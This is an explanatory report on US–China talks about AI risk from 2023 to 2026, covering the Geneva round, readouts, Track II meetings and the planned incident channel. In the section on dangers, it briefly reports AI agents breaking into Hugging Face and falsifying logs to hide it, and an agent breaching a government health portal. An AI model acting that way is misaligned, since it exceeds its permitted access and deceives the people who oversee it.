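# US–China talks on AI risk: official channels and unofficial dialogues

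## What the two countries talk about, and through which kinds of channel

Since 2023 the United States and China have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in meetings of officials, in talks between their presidents, at the United Nations, and in unofficial gatherings of scientists and former officials. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the official dialogue dates to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start one. Officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed for more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed it again at two more summits that autumn. The talks have so far produced statements of principle and a plan for a line for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI failures, but no binding agreement.

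### The two states and the dangers they discuss

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) describes the United States and China as the leaders in AI investment, research, development and deployment, together accounting for most of the world's progress in the field. That includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Safety rules that covered only one of the two countries would not apply to a large part of this work.

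Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

China describes the purpose of the talks more broadly than the United States does. When China announced the new dialogue in May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the "two leading AI powers" needed to promote the development of AI together and improve its governance, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits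 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not mean a system beyond human ability.

Three dangers come up repeatedly. One is misuse by non-state actors. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs exploiting AI. Biology is the usual example. A speech published by the Center for International Security and Strategy, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that AI could lower the technical barriers to harmful uses of biology,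 giving small groups or even individuals capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Rivals can discuss this danger fairly easily because neither gains from it.

Accidents are another, and the gravest kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents, which ran on models from the American company OpenAI, tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA, which cites Reuters for these facts, adds that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither case involved China, but an agent that can enter an Australian government portal can presumably enter a Chinese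 one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such an accident can also start a military escalation, which has the highest stakes of the three dangers and the least evidence behind it. According to the Tsinghua speech, a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack where mistrust is already deep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, raised a separate worry about speed. Liao told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations unless someone defines which decisions stay with people. Liao also conceded that the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or widen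 a war.

American and Chinese policy documents describe largely the same AI risks. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 government and company documents from both countries in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and coded each passage by the risk it described. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they settled disagreements about overlap by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they coded. They also finished before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources. Similar wording in policy papers also doesn't show how much either government would give up to reduce a risk.

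### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort meetings like these into "tracks". Two questions settle where a meeting belongs: who attends, and whom can they bind?

Track I talks are between officials who speak for their governments and can, within their instructions, commit them. The Geneva round was Track I. So was a September 2026 exchange that China's Commerce Ministry described as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The armed forces hold their own Track I meetings. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two in November 2026, one on crisis communications and one on unsafe encounters between the two militaries.

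Track 1.5 meetings mix serving officials with private participants. The officials may or may not have a mandate, and nothing said there commits a government. The meetings let officials hear ideas early and carry them back to their ministries. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports on a round in Beijing that August, the third in a series that began in 2023. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks sent representatives. On the American side, MLex names only the Asia Society, a private organisation, so the mix of officials and private participants can differ between the two sides.

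Track II meetings bring together scholars, scientists, former officials and company staff, none of whom can bind a government. Siddiqui and colleagues define Track II as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors "to build relationships and solve problems". A typical example is the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, which held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and experts talked off the record for four days and then issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which commits neither government to anything. The scientists' meetings on AI safety are also Track II.

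Some talks are hard to assign to one track. Siddiqui and colleagues count Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversations with Xi as Track II because Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, no longer held office. Xi did, so judged by who attended, the talks were closer to Track 1.5. Subjects also move between tracks. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes an unofficial round at which experts from both countries compared what they meant by "loss of control" and worked through scenarios. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, because Biden and Xi had already reached a consensus on that subject in Lima.

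### Readouts, and why two accounts of one meeting differ

After a Track I meeting, the public usually learns what happened from a readout, a summary published by one government. Unless otherwise noted, the other government has not approved it, so each government chooses which points to report and how to word them with its own audience in mind.

The two countries' accounts of their talks most often differ in what they leave out. The fact sheet the White House published after the May 2026 Beijing summit did not mention Taiwan, although Xi had warned at the summit that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict. Commersant, a Georgian news outlet, interpreted the omission as a sign that significant differences remained.

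The two governments use different names for their AI dialogue. After the Washington summit of September 2026, they published nearly identical sentences on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November", and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The otherwise close match suggests that officials drafted the passage together and let each government choose the name.

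The accounts of the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026 differ much more. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not mention weapons. In a longer version from Xinhua's Korean service (2026), Trump favours closer cooperation on agriculture, energy and SI, so each president keeps his own word for the technology even in a Chinese account. Washington had published no account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* went to press.

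Bessent then told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The evidence for the agreement is therefore one cabinet member's interview, which may well be accurate but deserves less weight than a commitment both governments have put in writing.

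### What a meeting can produce

The possible results of a meeting form a ladder, from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

1. An exchange of views. Each side explains its position and promises nothing. Geneva ended this way: both governments called the talks "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024), in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, reported, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no major substantive agreement in the public record. Some analysts want no more than this. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the new dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation.

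2. Parallel statements. Each government publishes its own text, and the texts match in substance, like the AI sentences of September 2026. Either side can later reword its version without asking the other.

3. A joint statement. Both governments issue one text, so they must settle every word, including the awkward ones. The form is within reach for these leaders. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, put out a joint statement that covered UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times, whose list of its subjects does not include AI.

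4. A confidence-building measure. This is a modest step, such as giving notice of an event, that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting their forces or technology. It stands above a joint statement because somebody has to do something afterwards: staff a line, send a warning, answer one. The two militaries have been working on a memorandum about accident prevention that would fit the description, but The Korea Times notes slow progress amid differing views within the US administration.

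5. A binding agreement. The parties accept legal obligations, and usually some form of verification, meaning a way to check whether the other side keeps them. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. The Washington summit closed without even a formal one, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observe.

The ladder ranks results by commitment, not usefulness. A frank exchange of views between engineers might prevent more harm than a vague joint statement. A single result can also belong on two rungs. The planned line for reporting AI incidents would be a confidence-building measure, but in the September texts the two countries only promise, in parallel statements, to establish it. McGuire suspects that the limited results of that summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

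### Export controls

Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related services to China. AI developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models. Siddiqui and colleagues date the semiconductor controls to 2020, under Trump's first administration, and count four expansions under Biden. In November 2026 Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, which required a licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they built up their own supply. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese firms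 can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

### Timeline

- November 2023: Biden and Xi agree near San Francisco to start a government dialogue on AI.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first round of the dialogue in Geneva.
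- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans, and not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- 19 May 2026: China announces that Trump and Xi, at their Beijing summit, agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: Officials discuss AI during trade consultations in the United States.
- 25–26 September 2026: After the Washington summit, both governments announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.
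- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

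## The first official dialogue: Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

An intergovernmental dialogue is a Track I exchange of views, held in one or more meetings, that does not oblige either government to change anything. In a negotiation, the two sides trade offers and demands until they agree on terms that require at least one of them to act differently. The same officials can do both, and a dialogue often prepares for a negotiation, so it matters whether each side thinks it is attending a dialogue or a negotiation.

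Before the Geneva meeting, an American official told reporters that US technology protection policies, which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Reuters). The official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), Washington expected no particular results, only an exchange of views on technical risks and a chance for each side to state its concerns directly. A senior official compared the talks to Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war.

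### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has only one sentence on AI, which says the two leaders agreed that talks between their governments should "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety".

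The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) reports that the two presidents agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". It does not mention AI risk or safety, whereas the American version committed the two governments to talks about the dangers of AI. Xi had also named AI, along with climate change, as an emerging area in which the two countries had common interests.

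After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed the press on its more than 20 results. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023) lists the AI talks with climate change under global governance, not under the separate heading for military, security and law enforcement matters.

Xi and Biden had already disagreed over technology restrictions at Woodside. Xi complained that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked for steps to lift the sanctions. Biden said the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security. Each government reported only its own president's remarks on the subject.

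The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear. Settling both took six months. Wang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed the subject in Bangkok in January 2024. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), held afterwards, an American official said the talks would probably take place in the spring but had no date yet. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also expected a spring meeting, which it described as the first under a "dialogue mechanism", a term that implies a series of meetings.

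Wang and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the meeting in Beijing on 26 April. It came under the third point of what Fudan University's account calls a five-point consensus. On 13 May, the day before the talks, the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) named the American delegation and limited the purpose to an exchange of views on how each government understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI. (NSC stands for the National Security Council, the president's security staff, and PRC for the People's Republic of China.)

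### Who went to Geneva

The two delegations met on 14 May 2024.

- **United States.** Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the delegation. It included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.
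- **China.** Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led for China. With the Foreign Ministry came the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

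Both governments published the same list of Chinese agencies. Neither side's list includes a defence ministry, although American officials had told reporters they would raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the participants as mid-level officials.

China's choice of who would lead its delegation attracted the most comment. Geopolitechs, a newsletter by a former international lawyer, notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles negotiations on global AI governance, but the ministry gave the Geneva talks to the department that manages relations with the United States. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of that relationship, much as it treats climate talks, and that AI safety came second. Washington sent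 White House technology staff and its technology envoy, which suggests that it wanted a specialist exchange about risks.

Wang's list of the Woodside results supports this interpretation, since it also puts AI next to climate. But the choice of leader is weak evidence of the whole delegation's purpose. Four of the Chinese agencies deal with science, industry, planning or the internet, and the published lists don't show who spoke. The US Commerce Department was also a relevant choice because it administers the export controls to which China objected.

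Analysts also disagree about how much technical expertise the delegations had. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) disputes his account of the American side, describing the channel as staffed by generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council, without the institutions that can test frontier models or have authority over them. Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "technical". Chhabra and Center both worked on technology policy, which is different from evaluating AI models. The Commerce Department housed the AI Safety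 Institute, which evaluates models, but the official statements name only the department.

The Asia Society adds that neither country put arms controllers in charge. Both delegations therefore lacked the officials most used to turning discussions of danger into limits and checks, though this probably mattered little for a first exchange of views.

### The two readouts compared

The two governments published separate summaries on 15 May. The White House released the American summary as *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Foreign Ministry department posted the Chinese summary on its social media account, and Geopolitechs (2024) published the original with a translation. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published an official English version, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

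| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the meeting | Talks on AI risk and safety | First meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other issues of concern to each side |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development for all countries, provided that AI systems are safe, secure and trustworthy | Economic and social development, with AI that is beneficial, safe and fair |
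| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
| United Nations | No mention; a general call for global consensus | The "main channel" for governing AI |
| What both sides affirmed | No shared conclusion | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
| Further contact | The United States affirms the need for open lines of communication | No date or plan for another meeting |

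The American text does not mention China's protest against US restrictions, and the Chinese text leaves out the US accusation of misuse.

The American spokeswoman, Adrienne Watson, did not explain what "misuse" meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, Associated Press). Geopolitechs takes it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which the US government often raises. But in the briefing before the meeting, a senior official objected to China's rapid use of AI in its military and national security sectors, which he thought undermined the security of the United States and its allies. "Misuse" may well have covered these uses as well as the ones Geopolitechs lists.

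The two sides also differed clearly on governance. China wanted the UN to lead and spoke of a global framework and standards. The Americans mentioned only consensus and, according to Geopolitechs, seemed reluctant to use words such as "rules" or "standards". China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) attributes China's preference partly to a wish to keep the US government and American companies from having decisive influence, and partly to the UN's appeal to developing countries without leading AI firms. American officials had focused mostly on the G7, a group of rich democracies which does not include China.

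The White House also changed its description of Woodside after the Geneva meeting. In November 2023 it had referred to "government talks", but after Geneva it wrote that the two leaders had affirmed the need to convene government *experts*. That word does not appear in the Chinese accounts of either meeting. The change is small, but it matches Singer's view that the two sides had expected different conversations.

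### What participants said afterwards

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, four people who had attended the Geneva talks described them to the Los Angeles Times. They said that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

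The newspaper does not name the four, and its account centers on the American delegation's hopes and disappointment. The "high hopes" also fit poorly with the May 2024 briefings, in which American officials said to expect no results. The officials may have privately hoped for more than they said, or the participants may remember the meeting as more disappointing than it was.

The part about export controls is well supported. China's readout includes the protest, and Geopolitechs had predicted within days of the meeting that Beijing would connect AI governance to the chip restrictions. China-US Focus wrote in June 2024 that the Chinese representatives had tried to get the United States to reverse its tightened technology limits and had proposed joint research projects. American officials had excluded both subjects the day before the meeting. China was thus asking for things that required a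 negotiation, while the United States had agreed only to a dialogue. Singer adds that a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024.

There is less evidence that the Chinese side thought runaway AI merely theoretical. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials found talk of loss of control "a bit abstract". He attributed this to China's focus on spreading AI through its economy, while American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. Some Chinese writing from the time also suggests this view. Geopolitechs wrote after Geneva that concrete research might still be needed to prove that extreme risks existed, although it was referring more to AI's role in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons than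 to systems that escape control.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI, or as unaware of its risks, as Chinese officials claim. He told the newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained openly about lacking computing power for frontier work. If Remler is right, some of the indifference in Geneva was a bargaining position. But his evidence about the laboratories comes mostly from 2026 and concerns companies, so it doesn't establish what Yang Tao's delegation believed in 2024.

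Chinese experts had doubts of their own about the American position. According to Geopolitechs, most of them cared more about China's right to develop AI than about extreme risks, and some thought China was already ahead in regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI content, check that their training data was legal and carry out safety evaluations. The United States had no AI law from Congress and relied mainly on voluntary commitments by companies and an executive order that might not survive the coming election. As a result, the Chinese government and Chinese firms had little confidence that Washington would regulate its own industry. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted Chinese experts who described China as open to cooperation and blamed American "hegemony" for undermining it.

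Sullivan, on the American side, described the same distrust. He said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The American delegation was always likely to face that suspicion, because it was warning of dangerous AI while its government restricted China's supply of chips.

### The second round that did not take place

In the summer of 2024 both governments suggested that there would be more talks. Before the Geneva meeting, a senior American official had called it groundwork for later rounds. In June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington wanted to continue. One possible subject for further talks, according to China-US Focus, is how each country aligns frontier AI systems with human values.

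The two governments came closest to a commitment on 27–28 August 2024, when Sullivan visited Wang in Beijing. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions only progress and next steps on AI safety and risk.

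The American omission is more significant because the same Chinese sentence also announced a call between military theatre commanders. The White House confirmed that call and said it would take place in the near future, but did not confirm the second round of AI talks. Washington may have been less committed to the round than Beijing suggested, or may not have wanted to announce a meeting without a date.

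According to the White House, Biden and Xi reviewed the work on AI risks at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. They also agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had not held a second round of talks by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

Neither account of the August meeting identifies an obstacle, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The US election was less than six months away when the delegations met in Geneva, and the Chinese government had reason to wait until it knew who would be president. The United States had also ruled out the subject China cared about most, and Chinese officials had shown little interest in the one the Americans came to discuss, so another meeting on the same terms would have offered either side little that was new.

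It is easier to explain why the talks stopped after the change of president. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend them. Sullivan says he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the new administration preferred a far more hands-off approach to AI and did not seem particularly interested. The Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the transition mainly because it was run by generalists, with no specialised institution to carry the work forward. That may be part of the reason, though a new president who wanted the talks could presumably have staffed them again. This explanation also cannot account for the eight months after Geneva, when the administration that had created the channel was still in office.

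### Did the Geneva meeting succeed?

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, and the two readouts share little beyond the fact that the two sides had an exchange about AI risk. The organisers had promised no more than that, so the lack of a joint text shows that the meeting was modest, not that a negotiation failed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also calls the results of the bilateral discussions "modest" and counts the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons as the most significant advance. The published evidence gives little reason to credit Geneva for the Lima agreement, since neither readout mentions nuclear weapons and the State Department was already pressing China on the subject before the delegations met.

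Some observers thought a text was the wrong goal. Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate in August 2024, concluded from the Geneva talks that no grand bargain was near because the subject was too broad and the two governments' aims were too far apart. Lucero recommended several narrower bargains, supported by both official and unofficial dialogues.

Better understanding is harder to measure. Geopolitechs called Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but considered it a success that two hostile governments had discussed AI calmly. RSIS valued the precedent. Each side certainly learned what the other wanted, although most of that had been public since Woodside. It is unclear whether anyone changed their mind. Singer finds that by 2026 China had begun to invest more in AI safety, and he cites tests for extreme risks at Shanghai AI Lab whose results resembled those of the American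 company Anthropic. He does not attribute the change to Geneva, and two years of progress in AI are at least as likely a cause.

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, proposed a simpler test at the time. She told the Associated Press, in a remark reprinted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, that the real verdict would be whether the talks continued. This is the fairest of the three standards because both governments had accepted it in advance, Beijing by calling Geneva a first meeting and Washington by calling it groundwork. By that standard, the dialogue failed under Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to start again in May 2026, but this was a new dialogue under a different administration.

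## How the official dialogue restarted in 2026

Official US–China dialogue on the dangers of AI lapsed for the first twenty months of Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. Many people had expected the new administration to restart a broader safety dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, but Washington remained lukewarm. American and Chinese officials still negotiated over AI in this period, mostly about chip exports and access to computing power.

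### Why the talks resumed

One explanation is alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. Geopolitechs asked in an earlier headline whether Mythos was restarting the safety dialogue, and Bessent gave the idea some support in May. He told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" in power and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. In the same answer, he said that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking about best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors.

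Bessent's remarks are weak evidence that Mythos led to the talks. He mentioned the two together but did not say that one had led to the other, and he didn't sound alarmed. He called America's lead good news, praised the three companies for cooperating voluntarily with the government, and said he did not want to stifle innovation. Still, his remarks show that by May a senior American official was worried about who might obtain the newest models. Trump's public comments on the Beijing talks, as quoted by Geopolitechs, do not mention Mythos.

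Bessent also connected the talks to the American lead. He described China as substantially behind but with a very advanced industry, which made it both a safe partner and a necessary one. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a similar point in November. He said that Trump's confidence about being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Mythos could have added to both concern and confidence, since it looked dangerous in the wrong hands and showed that American companies were ahead. If American interest in the talks depends partly on this confidence, it could fade if China caught up.

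### The Beijing summit and the summer of planning

Trump was noncommittal when Fox News asked him whether he and Xi had agreed on any guardrails for AI. He said they had discussed the subject and that "we want to have some guardrails", but that it was hard to propose them while the two countries were competing. He spent most of his answer on America's lead and the power plants that AI companies were building.

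China gave the first official confirmation at a routine briefing on 19 May. A reporter asked Guo Jiakun about accounts that the presidents had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, and Guo confirmed that they had agreed to launch one between their governments. The White House had not formally announced anything at that point, so the American evidence for the agreement came from the two interviews.

Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but in July the two governments were still planning them. Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, reported that the talks were planned for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The governments had not settled the exact dates, location, agenda or other participants. China expected to take another month to decide which ministries to send.

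One of the sources said China wanted technical engagement on AI, not political talks. If accurate, that would be a notable change, because several Americans remembered the Chinese delegation in Geneva as uninterested in technical risks. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group had modest expectations for the first meeting and thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

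The two governments continued to compete over AI while they planned the talks. The US government was considering new limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese authorities were discussing new curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. Both countries were also gathering partners. According to Quartz, 29 countries signed up in July to a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, while Pax Silica, a rival American-led initiative, had 35 members.

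The public heard little more before September. When reporters asked on 7 September about talks in the coming weeks, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng, Xinhua, 2026).

### The first exchange, inside the trade consultations

The exchange took place in New York during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead these consultations for their governments, also led the discussion of AI, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The agenda also covered reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of a trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur.

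Both sides described the meeting positively. Bessent called it "very successful", according to Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese description, reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase Chinese officials use for many meetings. When China's Commerce Ministry confirmed this "first" AI dialogue on 24 September, it did not describe the content or any other participants, and calling the dialogue the first left out the Geneva talks.

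Two later reports suggest what the September exchange covered. Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), an article on the American news site Axios. In an article of 2 October, republished by the financial site Wallstreetcn, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, cited a person involved on the Chinese negotiating side. This person said that time had been very short and that the two countries therefore planned to take up specific issues in November. The exchange thus seems to have prepared one announcement for the summit and postponed the details.

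### What the Washington summit added

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their results the following night and day. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes an eight-point consensus that included AI and a $30 billion tariff reduction. On AI, the presidents approved the incident channel and a regular dialogue, with another exchange in November. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

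The White House and Chinese texts both give the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". After Woodside the White House had mentioned only risks and safety, so the word "benefits" moves the American position toward the Chinese one. It gives Chinese officials a basis for raising subjects such as access to technology, which American officials can no longer say are entirely outside the dialogue. But the Trump administration often talks about the benefits of AI, so its officials may have wanted the word as much as the Chinese did.

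The incident channel was the more concrete of the two results, but the announcement left open how it would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Trump backed the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the term. He wrote on his social media platform that Xi, "like almost everyone else", seemed to like the new name, which Trump called "far more accurate and important" than "artificial intelligence".

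China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. It added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus. This suggests the question was still open, which is hard to square with the White House's claim of an agreement. The ministry avoided adopting the term but did not publicly contradict Trump.

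Chinese officials continued to use the term "AI", as Guo did two days later when a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports his answer that China wanted to continue the dialogue but still regarded the United Nations as the main channel.

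The disagreement has done little visible harm, since both governments evidently mean the same technology and their texts otherwise match. It could matter more once officials start writing definitions. A rule about "SI incidents" would need to explicitly cover ordinary AI agents, like those behind the break-ins of 2026. The two governments would also have to decide whether a joint statement could use both names, which they have so far avoided by publishing separate texts.

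### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report based on his prepared remarks. He said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, and he named three pieces of work:

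- a direct channel through which each government would alert the other to serious incidents;
- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release;
- an exchange of best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

The second item was new. In May Bessent had spoken of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and the September texts mentioned only an exchange of views and a channel. Engineers in both countries already test models before release, so they could compare methods without either government accepting a limit. The subject is still delicate, because a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal what a model can do. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, but an exchange of methods would not require him to add any.

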